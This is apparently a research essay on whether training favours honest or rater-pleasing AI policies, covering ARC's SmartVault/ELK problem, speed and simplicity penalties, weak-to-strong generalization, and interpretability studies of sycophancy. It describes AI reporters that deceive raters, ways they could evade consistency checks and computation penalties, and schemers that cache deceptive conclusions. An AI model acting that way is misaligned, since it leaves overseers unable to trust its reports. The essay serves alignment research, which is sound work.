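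For example, the rater-pleasing network's check might require the world model to be logically consistent. Consistent world models are rare, so this saves *C* bits and brings the rater-pleasing total down to *N* + 1,000 − *C*. An honest network can check for consistency as well as agreement, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose that consistency alone settles 4,000 of the 10,000 bits that agreement would have saved. Agreement then saves only 6,000 more, and the honest total is *N* + 11,000 − *C* − 6,000, or *N* + 5,000 − *C*. The honest total is again the larger one, this time by 4,000 bits. Hubinger calls this the composition problem.

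A more damaging check could require the world model to predict one part of every training video from another. This might force the second stage to contain most of the world model, including how people use language. Agreement would then have little left to recover, while the honest network would still have the added complexity of its dictionary in the first stage.

Hubinger's repair is to apply the check to all possible inputs instead of the training inputs, so that it cannot smuggle in information about the data. The honest and predicted answers will not agree on every conceivable input, though, because people cannot understand every situation. So the check has to apply only where the modelled human *should* understand the question. This creates new problems:

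- **Understandability.** Testing whether the human *does* answer correctly would make agreement automatic. Testing whether the human *should* be able to answer needs a separate standard, and describing that standard costs bits.
- **Event avoidance.** The second stage can choose a slightly false model of people who never let some complicated event happen, such as living for a million years. The check then becomes easier to pass, because the two heads never need to agree about that event.
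- **"Rocks for brains".** The second stage can contain a human who understands nothing. No question is then one that this human should understand, so the check passes everywhere. Since such a human is easy to describe, passing is no longer rare, and the saving disappears.

Hubinger considered the rocks-for-brains problem essentially fatal to the repaired method, just as the training-data problem seemed fatal to the original. One possible fix is to define a set of basic factual questions without mentioning the human model and check agreement only on those.

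The original calculation also assumes that splitting the parameters into two stages adds no penalty. Under a Gaussian prior, the penalty on a parameter grows with its square, so two parameters of size *w*/2 together incur half the penalty of one of size *w*. This prior therefore favors dividing the work evenly between the stages, which may not be the split the honest network needs. If the penalty were proportional to the parameter's size, an even split would have no advantage.

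A commenter on Hubinger's post questioned whether a dictionary is enough for honesty. A person asked how to design a chair could give thousands of true answers, and choosing a useful one depends on what the asker values. An honest policy for open questions might therefore need its own model of the human as well as the dictionary. One reply suggested using the honest head only for closed factual questions and choosing the most useful answer through a debate that draws on that head. The commenter thought this moved much of the difficulty to judging the debate. The bit counts above are therefore most relevant to questions with a single right answer, such as whether the diamond is in the vault.

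In ARC's set-up, Christiano and colleagues consider two related ways to offset the complexity of translation, one of which rewards a reporter for working with few possible predictors. A translator gives gibberish if the predictor's variables change their meanings, while a human simulator works with any predictor that produces footage. The translator's bits therefore also help to describe the predictor. But a human simulator can pass this test by memorising the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. Memorising takes few bits if the predictor applies a few simple laws many times.

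The other idea is to compress the translator itself. The reporter could record that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle, then look for a function of the predictor's variables that fits these facts, instead of spelling out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. This could be simpler than recording everything a person knows about diamonds. It would work only if some simple condition ruled out the human simulator, which also fits the facts, and Christiano and colleagues do not know whether one exists.

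### What happens when errors are easy to imitate

Researchers can change how easily a network can predict its supervisor's mistakes, though they cannot count the bits in its dictionary. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI study, fine-tuned large pretrained language models on labels produced by smaller ones. The small model stands in for a human rater and the large one for an AI that knows more than the rater. The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers, which is 0 if it does no better than the small model and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

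The study trained all students to match their supervisors' labels, but larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student still began to learn the supervisor's errors, and its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment improved the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on language tasks, but this is not a usable method because it requires correct labels.

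To test how much the type of error matters, the researchers built supervisors whose mistakes a student could or could not predict. They trained simple classifiers on numerical features extracted from a GPT-4-family model for science questions. The supervisor saw only the first *k* features and the student saw more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead took the correct labels and flipped some at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's performance, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

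In the closest test of the pointer argument, researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating whether the supervisor thought the answer correct, and asked for the student's opinion. The student could then please the supervisor by copying one word. The average recovered share fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though the results varied widely between tasks.

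The same students that had outperformed their supervisors stopped doing so when imitation became trivial. This is what we would expect from Christiano's argument if the pointer is simple enough. But the experiment made the pointer almost trivially simple by design, so it doesn't show how complex the pointer is in ordinary training. The researchers also warned that their main results might be too optimistic, because they had not pretrained the students to predict small models, whereas future models will have learned from human text to predict human raters.

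*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) also shows that the supervisor's errors matter. It proves a bound on the student's error, which captures the intuition that a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. A rater-pleasing policy with an accurate model of the rater would not meet this condition, since it can fit the mistakes exactly.

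### Truth against consistent error

The students in these experiments start with knowledge from pretraining, so the results don't isolate what the training objective favors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on text that contradicts itself. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, a generator picks one of many possible errors for each problem. In the coherent condition, a single false rule produces all the wrong answers to problems of a given type.

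Comparing the right answer with a single wrong one can overstate a model's preference for right answers. If a model gives half its probability to the right answer and spreads the other half evenly over ten wrong ones, the right answer has a probability of 50 percent and each wrong answer 5 percent, even though the model has no preference between right and wrong. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of every wrong answer that the generator could have produced, about 12 per problem on average. On this measure, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the right answer a share of 50 percent.

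With random errors, the largest model in the main series, with 86 million parameters, gave the right answer a 59.0 percent share. Smaller models gave it less than 50 percent, but this is partly a measurement problem, since the smallest models assign some probability to strings they have never seen. With coherent errors, no model preferred the right answer. Its share was between 46.7 and 49.3 percent on problems where the right and wrong solutions were equally long. The preference then depended on how common each solution was. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent.

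The same test on Wikipedia text replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of real and altered paragraphs preferred the real version in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs, so they did not favor the true version there either.

Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference for the truth grows with the length of the false system's description. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that training favours whichever account takes fewer bits. One test used a rule that gets a multiplication wrong by adding a number from a table, and varied the table's length. If training penalised a falsehood for extra bits, a longer table should have raised the right answer's share. At 86 million parameters, the share was 55.6 percent for a table of one number, 51.9 percent for four, 52.6 percent for 16 and 51.3 percent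 for 64. The single-number table is itself a coherent false rule, and the model still favoured the truth over it, so a false rule's coherence does not always prevent this preference. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for that exception.

The predictability of the errors made a clearer difference. In another experiment, on models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the last digit of one visible number determined which offset from a table of ten produced the wrong answer. Models can learn this rule, and the right answer's share was 43 to 45 percent, against 54 to 57 percent when the generator picked errors at random. The right answer still had more probability than the particular wrong answer in the training text, with 65 percent of their combined total at 474 million parameters. The saved results cannot rule out that the low share partly reflects models being less sure of their arithmetic.

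These results weaken the premise that errors are simpler to encode than truths, since the models did not favor coherent false arithmetic over correct arithmetic when both were equally frequent. They also don't support the hope that truths are simpler. For the rating problem, the relevant comparison is between careless slips, which training partly filters out, and mistakes that follow from raters' beliefs, which training may not filter out. Krestnikov's models had no rater to model and no separate picture of the world to report, so the experiments do not measure how much complexity a dictionary or a pointer adds. The experiments test which solution a model assigns higher probability in text, and Krestnikov describes compression as a motivation for the work, not a measured mechanism. How closely gradient descent tracks description length is a separate question.

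### What pretraining has already paid for

A policy's description length depends on what the learner already has. A language model is trained on billions of sentences that connect words to one another and to events before anybody rates its answers. If this training has already produced a mapping between words and what they describe, a simplicity preference during later training would penalize only the changes needed to use that mapping.

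*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* offers some evidence that large models already have most of the knowledge they need, at least for familiar tasks. On many of the seven language tasks tested, the largest models did nearly as well after seeing five examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. Five examples are too few to supply much of the knowledge these tasks require, so the models must already have had most of it.

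Another test looked for answers in the models' internal activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, on correct labels. Its accuracy averaged 72 percent, against 82 percent for fine-tuning the whole model. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78 percent, closing 60 percent of the gap. Fine-tuning on imperfect labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. But a probe still needs correct labels, and the raters in the SmartVault do not have them for the cases that matter.

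Many of these tasks resemble questions that people discuss online, so pretraining had probably covered them at least indirectly. To avoid this, the researchers tried image models trained on pictures without labels. They trained a linear classifier on such a model's features, using 40,000 labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier. The student recovered about half of the gap. The features already separated the categories well enough for imperfect labels to identify them, which suggests that a dictionary can be short even for concepts no one has taught the model in words. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a similar result for a simple mathematical model, in which the student learns the easy, task-specific features from the teacher and uses its own pretraining to get harder features that the teacher cannot capture.

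But the image model had no ready-made model of AlexNet to point to, whereas a language model trained on human text has a model of human raters. Pretraining thus reduces the added complexity of both the pointer and the dictionary, and the odds depend on the difference that remains. That difference may be small for everyday facts, which people have described correctly many times. In the SmartVault, the hard cases involve tampering that no person understands, so human text contains no correct descriptions of it. Human text does contain many examples of people believing what a camera shows them.

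## Whether the fastest policy is honest

A preference for short descriptions can favour either the honest or the rater-pleasing policy, depending on how much the model already knows about raters and about the meanings of words. A preference for little computation seems more favourable to honesty. In the SmartVault example, the human simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator seems able to look up the answer in the predictor's internal state.

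The argument has four premises:

1. Both policies work out what happened.
2. The rater-pleasing policy then also works out what the rater would conclude from the visible evidence.
3. That inference takes more computation than translating what happened into the rater's terms.
4. Training prefers the policy that computes less, and the preference is strong enough for the difference to matter.

Developers could try to make the fourth premise true. Christiano and colleagues consider adding the reporter's running time to its training loss, or capping its computation. Gradient descent can't use a measured running time, so in practice developers would estimate it from the reporter's structure and the input. The penalty applies to each question separately, which should help the translator when the question is narrow.

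The size of the difference depends on what the penalty covers. Suppose a predictor does a billion operations, translating its result takes 1 million, and simulating the rater takes 10 million. The simulator is ten times as slow as the translator, but using it makes the whole system only 0.9 percent slower. A penalty on the reporter alone would reflect the tenfold difference. A chatbot has no separate reporter, so its developers would have to penalise the whole network, and the preference for speed would have to be sensitive to differences of about 1 percent.

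### Paying for the same inference twice

Large predictors are a problem for this argument, as they are for a complexity penalty. If the predictor has 10 trillion nodes, almost any question may involve a great many of them, and reading them takes time even if each needs little work. If simulating the human took a fixed amount of time, the translator would be slower than the human simulator once the predictor was large enough.

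Christiano and colleagues think the translator may keep its advantage anyway, because the amount of computation needed to simulate the human isn't fixed. The simulation requires inference, which means reasoning backwards from evidence to its likely causes, and this quickly gets hard. With 100 unknown facts, each true or false, there are about 10^30 combinations to consider. No reporter can do this inference exactly, so the simulator does it as well as it can, and makes fewer errors the more computation it uses.

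Suppose an operator knows of a hundred software flaws in the camera, uses flaw 9 to fake the footage, and labels the episode as tampering. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. To match the operator's label, a simulator has to search through the flaws until it finds the right one. The predictor has already found flaw 9, since otherwise it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. The translator reads that result from the predictor, while the simulator takes only the footage and the actions from it and has to repeat the search.

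As developers build better predictors, they can ask about situations that take more inference to understand. The simulator then has to do more work to match the labels, while the translator reuses the predictor's extra work. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger makes the same point in terms of accuracy. He argues that no finite reporter can do perfect inference, so its errors depend on how much computation goes into inferring what happened, and the translator starts with all the computation the predictor has already done.

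Reuse could help the translator more under a speed penalty than under a simplicity penalty. The translator can have a shorter description because it doesn't specify the human's model, but only by up to the length of that model. The time it saves by not doing inference in the model has no such limit, because inference in a model of fixed length can take any amount of computation.

### When simulating the rater is easy

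The advantage disappears if the training questions do not require hard inference. Suppose simulating the rater always takes 10 million operations, and the translator has to read 0.1 percent of the predictor's nodes, at one operation each. The table compares this case with one in which the simulator needs operations equal to 1 percent of the number of nodes to keep matching the labels. All the figures are invented.

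| Nodes in the predictor | Translator | Simulator, easy inference | Simulator, hard inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 1 million operations | 10 million | 10 million |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10 trillion | 10 billion | 10 million | 100 billion |

With hard inference, the translator is ten times faster than the rater-pleasing reporter at every size. With easy inference, it is ten times faster at a billion nodes, equally fast at 10 billion and a thousand times slower at 10 trillion. In that case, a developer who gets an honest reporter by using a speed penalty on a small predictor could get a rater-pleasing one from the same penalty on a larger predictor.

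The Game of Life example from Christiano and colleagues is also a case of easy inference. To report whether a particular object is at a certain place, the translator compares the cells there with the object's exact pattern, which takes time proportional to the number of cells. The simulator only has to check whether the counts of live cells fit the way such objects move. Christiano and colleagues assume that people would use coarser counts for larger objects, so the simulator's running time grows more slowly than the number of cells, and it is faster than the translator for large enough objects. The example also assumes that the translator checks every cell. If no other common pattern looks much like the object, checking a few dozen random cells would identify it almost as reliably and remove most of the translator's extra running time.

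Developers could respond by training on harder questions. Suppose checking one camera flaw takes 100,000 operations, so a hundred flaws take the 10 million operations in the example. If the operator can choose among a million tricks, checking them all takes 100 billion operations, and the translator is ten times faster than that even with 10 trillion nodes. Developers might need only a modest number of such questions, so they could afford to spend a lot on labelling each one.

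But a hard question favors the translator only if the predictor has already used a lot of computation to solve it and the simulator can't solve it with less by another route. If the operator encrypts a message and asks what it says, the simulator can't answer, but neither can the translator, because the predictor hasn't decrypted the message. Both reporters then get the same loss. Christiano and colleagues have no method for producing useful questions, but they can't rule out that a clever dataset would contain enough of them. They found this counterexample much less discouraging than their earlier ones.

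AI assistants may also improve the raters' understanding. A rater-pleasing policy would then have to simulate people together with their assistants, which could take far more than 10 million operations. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a 2022 review of the entries to its contest on the SmartVault problem, allows that this stronger simulator might be too slow, or might answer every question correctly. It adds that showing either would need a new argument, as would showing that the difficulty affects the questions used in training.

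### Cheaper ways to save time

Even if the translator is faster, a slow simulator can become faster without becoming honest. It might recognise routine footage and answer without simulating anything, or consider only the most common kinds of tampering. According to *Musings on the Speed Prior*, honesty is favoured only if switching to it saves more loss and computation per extra bit of description than any other change to the reporter.

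Some made-up numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose that honesty takes 9,000 more bits than rater-pleasing, as in Christiano's example, and cuts the average computation per answer from 10 million operations to 1 million. That saves 1,000 operations per bit. Now suppose that a 500-bit rule recognises questions about routine footage, which are 95 percent of the total, and answers "yes" with almost no computation. Adding the rule cuts the simulator's average to 500,000 operations, which saves 19,000 per bit and makes it faster than a translator without the rule. A translator with the same rule would average 50,000 operations, but switching to honesty would then save only 450,000, or 50 per bit, a twentieth of the saving per bit without the rule.

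Hubinger thinks the speed argument fails mainly because of description length. A penalty on time alone could favour a table of memorised answers, so the prior must penalise length too, and the translator's description may be much longer than the rater-pleasing policy's.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the best-scoring reporter doesn't need to be honest, as long as it contains a translator. Suppose the reporter has to identify which of a million tricks the operator used. It could avoid most of the search by reading the trick from the predictor's state, and then work out how a rater would react to it. Its answers might still mislead people, but training would have found a way to read the predictor, which they regard as the hardest part of the problem.

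The developers would then have to extract the translator. If they knew the reporter's other shortcuts, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with those shortcuts, then discard the shortcuts. They probably won't know them, so Christiano and colleagues suggest imitative generalization, which searches for information that would help people do a task well instead of training a network to do the task directly. People with AI assistance would use whatever information the search had found, including instructions for translating, to score as well as possible on the speed-penalised task. Afterwards the same people would use the information to give true answers. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50 percent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical dishonest reporter to contain a translator.

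### Knowing what the rater will believe before knowing the truth

The simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator needs facts about the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising reporters for using "downstream" variables, those the predictor computes late. One crude way is to attach a question-answering part to each layer of the network and prefer the parts attached to earlier layers.

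A reporter could evade this penalty by reading only the earliest inputs and redoing the predictor's work itself, so the penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. In their more exact version, the reporter gets the earlier footage, the actions, and the random numbers from which the predictor generated one particular future, but not the predictor's internal state. It must recompute any variable it uses, and later variables take longer because everything before them must be computed first. The developers can then simply penalise running time.

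Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after the robber has gone. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the computation reaches the theft. The simulator has to continue to the end of the footage, because what a viewer will conclude depends on whether the screen rips.

But the viewers' belief can also become clear first. Suppose a skilful robber rigs the camera at minute 10 so that it always shows the diamond, then decides at minute 30 whether to take it, and does so only if no clue can reach the viewers. A reporter can establish by minute 10 that the viewers will go on believing the diamond is safe, but it can't establish whether they are right until minute 30. A fast reporter could follow the rule "answer yes as soon as it is clear either that the diamond will stay or that the viewers will think so". This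 rule makes no mistakes on error-free training labels, since belief and truth agree there. It can also stop early in two cases, while the honest reporter can do so in only one. If this ever saves time in training, the penalty meant to favour the honest reporter favours this rule instead, and the rule answers yes even when the diamond is stolen.

Looking for two kinds of early evidence itself takes computation, so the rule is worthwhile only if running the predictor further takes a lot of it. With a very large predictor, even a small chance of stopping early can justify a long search for a reason to stop. But one half of the rule is an honest test of whether the diamond will stay, and Christiano and colleagues hoped to extract a translator from this sort of reporter.

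Several of the 197 entries in the 2022 contest proposed to penalise a reporter for reading many of the predictor's activations, which are the numbers that its units output, instead of late ones. According to the Alignment Research Center, a version of the same counterexample defeats them, because fewer activations may be enough to settle what a person will believe than to settle what is true. Its reviewers also discuss two variations:

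- **Fixed activations.** The developers could let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of statements in an internal language, with each fact wherever there happened to be room. A reporter that always looked in the same place would then often find nothing relevant.
- **Random activations.** The developers could train many reporters, each on a random part of the predictor's state, and hope that some parts contain enough for translation and too little for simulation. If simulation needs far fewer activations, then nearly every part that allows translation also allows simulation.

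Another group of entries would compress the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what a person would see. The reviewers' counterexample is a compressor that simulates the human and stores only the human's conclusions, which take less space than the truth. They weren't sure that this is computationally feasible, because the obvious way to do it involves listing every possible world. They also thought the proposal made a dishonest reporter's job harder.

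### Rater-pleasing from memory

The extra-step argument assumes that a policy models the rater afresh for every question. *Musings on the Speed Prior* discusses a parallel argument about schemers. A schemer has to plan how to do the task, as a non-deceptive model does, and also deduce that doing the task well serves its own goals, so speed seems to favour the non-deceptive model. But a model with memory can make the deduction once and store the conclusion, which reduces the extra computation per question to a lookup.

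A rater-pleasing policy can store conclusions about raters in the same way. In the SmartVault it might use the rule "say yes if the footage shows a diamond". This rule needs an image classifier but no model of human reasoning, and it agrees with an ordinary viewer in almost every episode. It could easily be faster than a translator that has to find the diamond among billions of variables.

Developers can penalise the rule by training on questions that it gets wrong and careful raters get right, such as an episode in which the screen rips but the camera still shows most of the diamond. The policy can store an exception for ripped screens, and then another for frozen clocks, but each exception lengthens its description. The honest policy can also speed itself up by storing translations of common words. Stored habits therefore compete best when the training questions are repetitive. If the questions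 vary enough, the policy has to either model the rater, which brings back the extra step, or find out what happened.

Penalising computation time could also lead training to a policy that relies on habits instead of simulating the human, but still isn't honest. This policy might be less dangerous in one way, because it could not predict how a rater would react to a new kind of deception. But it would still report that the diamond is safe when a thief has taped a photograph over the camera lens.

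### Skipping the truth

A rater-pleasing policy may not need to work out the true answer. Suppose a chatbot receives an invoice with a thousand entries and a printed total, and a user asks whether the total is right. An honest answer takes about a thousand additions. If raters usually trust printed totals, the rater-pleasing policy can answer "yes" without adding anything. On such questions the honest policy takes more computation, so a speed penalty works against it.

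The SmartVault example excludes this by design, because the predictor must already account for any tampering in order to predict the footage. A chatbot has no separate task that requires it to add up the invoice. Its training on text may have taught it how to add, but it still has to do this sum.

Part of the argument still holds if raters label carefully. If they check the totals and some of the printed ones are wrong, a policy that always says "yes" loses marks. To avoid this, a policy has to do the additions or predict which totals the raters will check, which may be impossible if they choose at random. So the premise that both policies work out the truth is most plausible for questions whose answers raters verify, and least plausible for questions they answer on sight, where we would also most expect them to be wrong.

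The harder the question, the more computation a policy saves by not working out the truth. Developers who want rater simulation to take a lot of computation would choose questions that require a lot of inference, as in the case of the million camera tricks. In a chatbot, the same questions may make honesty take more computation, while "the footage looks fine" takes as little as ever. Hard questions favour honesty only if some other part of the training already forces the model to solve them.

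### Making dishonest stories harder to maintain

Another way to increase the computation a rater-pleaser needs is to compare its answers across many inputs. A human simulator treats each episode separately and gives the answer that would convince somebody who saw that episode. People might notice if two episodes have almost identical actions but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where they could have seen it themselves.

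Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Suppose the SmartVault has a 1 percent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 percent chance of corrupting the camera so that nothing seems wrong. One of its actions, repeatedly reading the same memory address, looks harmless but helps corrupt the camera. After this action, the predictor's estimate of the chance of tampering is 49 percent, while a person's would still be 1 percent. The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50 percent chance of looking safe, while the person gives it about 2 percent.

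In the person's model, a successful defence and tampering are equally likely explanations whenever the diamond looks safe. Averaged over many episodes, the simulator therefore reports a 25 percent chance of tampering, a 25 percent chance that the diamond is safe, and almost no chance of both. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be about 6 percent. The translator reports 49 percent for tampering, 1 percent for a safe diamond and about 0.5 percent for both, as expected for independent events. A penalty for treating tampering and safety as almost mutually exclusive would therefore fall on the simulator but not the translator.

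To avoid the penalty, a dishonest reporter has to consider whether its answer is consistent with its answers to other inputs, and it may not know which inputs the developers will compare. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially. An honest reporter doesn't have to plan for them, because its answers all describe the same world. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful but untrusted provers. Two provers who can't communicate can convince the verifier of many more kinds of true claim than a single prover can, because neither knows what the other has been asked, which makes a false story very hard to keep consistent. They hoped that honesty might similarly become the easiest way for a reporter to avoid the penalty.

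They still doubted that the fastest policy would be honest. They suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, and people usually need other considerations, such as simplicity, to choose between consistent stories. Cheating may also take little computation. The reporter could start from the human simulator's answers, look for events that these answers link too strongly, and adjust the answers in the opposite direction. Most of this work depends only on the human's model, so the computation it takes doesn't grow with the predictor.

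One step does depend on the predictor. The reporter has to determine whether the person overestimates or underestimates how often the diamond will look safe, and running the predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation. But a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human's model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*, the intermediate model can detect many of the person's errors by itself. Running it a million times would take about 2 million *N* operations, while a translator that reads 0.1 percent of the predictor would take a billion *N*, or 500 times as many.

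The cheating reporter might even score better than the honest one on a consistency check. The person's model contains errors, so true answers will sometimes look inconsistent to that person, while the cheating reporter can adjust its answers to pass the check. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether this rules out the approach. They said their argument against consistency checks was far from conclusive, and thought some other check might still give the honest reporter a large computational advantage.

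The checks also constrain answers to some questions less than others. Entrants in the 2022 contest used consistency requirements to stop reporters from making up answers where people are uncertain. The Alignment Research Center points out that some facts, such as events on the far side of the Moon, may have no connection with any other answer, so a reporter could invent them freely. Developers can leave out questions that clearly don't matter to the vault, but not the question of whether somebody tampered with the camera. When tampering is a realistic possibility, the footage may fit either answer.

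### When depth is what counts

Penalising depth instead of total work changes most of these calculations and helps the translator. If the translator only has to combine information from many nodes, it can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Reading a million nodes this way takes 20 levels of gates, and reading 10 billion takes 34. As the predictor grows from a billion nodes to 10 trillion, the translator's total work increases ten-thousandfold but its depth increases by only 14 levels. Comparing all 10,000 cells of a large Game of Life object also takes only about 14 levels, so the slow growth that favoured the simulator there almost disappears.

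The simulator also benefits from a penalty on depth, especially on the questions that developers would have designed to defeat it. It can check a million camera tricks in parallel, then use 20 more levels to see whether any check found something. With a hundred tricks, that last step would need seven levels, so ten thousand times as much work adds only 13 levels. A question that is hard because there are many possibilities therefore gives the translator a large advantage under a penalty on total work but very little under a penalty on depth.

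A simulator that needs the final footage can't start until the predictor has finished, while the translator can start from an earlier layer. A depth penalty on the whole computation therefore resembles the penalty on downstream variables, and it has the same weakness when the network can work out the rater's belief before the truth. A rater-pleasing network could also reduce its depth by estimating the rater's likely reaction in parallel with the events, or by using a stored rule such as "say yes if the footage shows a diamond", which can be very shallow.

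Many networks run the same number of layers on every input, so the penalty would have no effect on them unless developers let the network stop early or trained it with fewer layers. Where it does have an effect, it penalizes simulating some raters more than others. An auditor tracing a payment through a series of accounts has to identify each account before checking the next, and simulating that auditor may take just as many sequential steps. Simulating a guard who checks that each of fifty cameras shows a diamond adds hardly any depth, because the checks can run in parallel.

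## Whether language models spend extra computation on pleasing the rater

If pleasing a rater takes an extra step, researchers should be able to find that step in real language models. Most of the experiments concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Some researchers look for the layer at which the model's answer turns false. Others measure how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, or train models on tasks where an honest answer is harder to produce than a dishonest one.

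The argument is about the minimum computation each policy needs, while the experiments measure how much computation particular models use, or in what order. A language model usually runs all its layers on every input, so if its answer changes from true to false near the last layer, that shows the order of events inside that network, but not whether an honest network would need as many layers. Likewise, a model may write a thousand words of reasoning about a question it could have answered immediately.

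In most of these experiments, the model also receives the rater's opinion, whereas the human simulator in the SmartVault has to infer it. If a user writes "I believe the answer is B", for example, the chatbot only has to read the letter. So even if pleasing the rater takes little extra computation in these experiments, it could take a lot when the model has to work out what the rater believes.

### Where in the network the answer turns

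Researchers often use the logit lens to see which answer a network would give partway through its computation. They apply the final output step to the internal state after some layer, skipping the remaining layers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) read predictions from intermediate layers while giving models worked examples with wrong labels. The wrong labels made little difference in early layers, but after a critical layer accuracy fell progressively, so the models had better answers partway through than at the end. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another, copied the false labels in late layers, and removing these heads reduced the decline.

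Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, applied the lens to sycophancy. They gave four-option exam questions to seven models of about 7 billion parameters, and added a wrong opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's has a clear lead in the first ten layers. When the prompt contains no opinion, the right answer pulls ahead from about layer 16. When the user gives a wrong opinion, the user's answer gains instead and dominates from about layer 19.

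When the prompt includes an opinion, the right answer never gains a strong lead at any layer, so the network does not plainly find the truth and then discard it, despite the paper's title. The honest and sycophantic answers take shape over roughly the same layers, so the sycophantic answer does not look like an honest answer plus a later correction.

Wang and colleagues also swapped internal states between runs with and without an opinion. Putting the state from the run without an opinion into the run with one cut Llama's sycophancy by 36 percent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 percent. But they made the swap at layer 32, where the state almost completely determines the output, so the results provide little evidence about how the bias arose.

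Introducing the user as a beginner or an expert changed a model's sycophancy by at most 4.4 percent, and its internal states were nearly the same across levels of expertise. This fits a stored habit of agreeing better than a detailed simulation of the rater, although a model that simulates the rater wouldn't need the user's credentials either when the prompt already states the user's opinion.

A later experiment separates reading the user's opinion from choosing the answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions that each model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after a user's suggestion. For comparison, they also swapped the letters of two options, which gives a model an honest reason to change its output. If helium moves from D to B, a model that tracks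 the content changes its answer from D to B without any pressure from the user.

They then copied the internal state from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time, to see whether this restored the original answer. In Llama-3.1-8B with swapped letters, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the network starts to retrieve its answer. With a user's opinion, copying started to restore the answer at about layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last position in the prompt several layers before retrieval began.

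Largely the same heads retrieve the answer when the letters are swapped and when the user gives an opinion, and a head's effects in the two cases have a correlation of 0.85. A different, smaller group of earlier heads carries the opinion. Removing a few of these eliminated most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected accuracy on plain questions, though in the other two models the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

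So the network appears to retrieve one answer, and the person's opinion changes which answer that is. The extra computation is a few attention heads reading the opinion. This resembles Christiano's pointer, a short instruction to look up what the person thinks, much more than a second round of reasoning.

When the user only objects ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), the model has no new answer to copy, and only four of the ten most important heads are the same as before. Several of the others carry the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This does seem to be an additional operation on a true answer. However, the model had already written that answer one turn earlier, so the heads could be reading it from the conversation instead of working it out.

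### A check that agreement can skip

If sycophancy takes additional parts of the network, disabling those parts should make a model more honest, as it did in the experiment on opinion heads. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found heads for which disabling them made a model less honest. Pandey ranked the heads of twelve open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, by how differently they respond to a user who is wrong and a user who is right, then ranked them again by how differently they respond to true and false statements with no user involved. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads appeared in both rankings, with a median of 67 percent.

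Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy in judging plain statements only rose from 69 to 70 percent. The heads seem to carry a signal that the user is mistaken, and the model agrees with the user more often without it.

In this set-up, honesty rather than rater-pleasing depends on an additional component. The difference may come from the form of the question. A model choosing among four options can ignore the user's opinion, and has to read it in order to give in to it. When the user has just made a false assertion, the model can go along with it, but has to notice the error in order to object. If so, which policy takes the extra step depends on what the model would do by default.

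Both experiments count the parts of a network that matter to an answer, but the network runs all of its heads either way. Silencing heads is also less informative in large models. At 70 billion parameters, the shared heads can still produce the effect, but the model no longer depends on them, probably because other heads carry the same information. One of the accuracy checks is weak, because Qwen3-8B scored 50 percent before and after, about what guessing would score on a true-or-false test.

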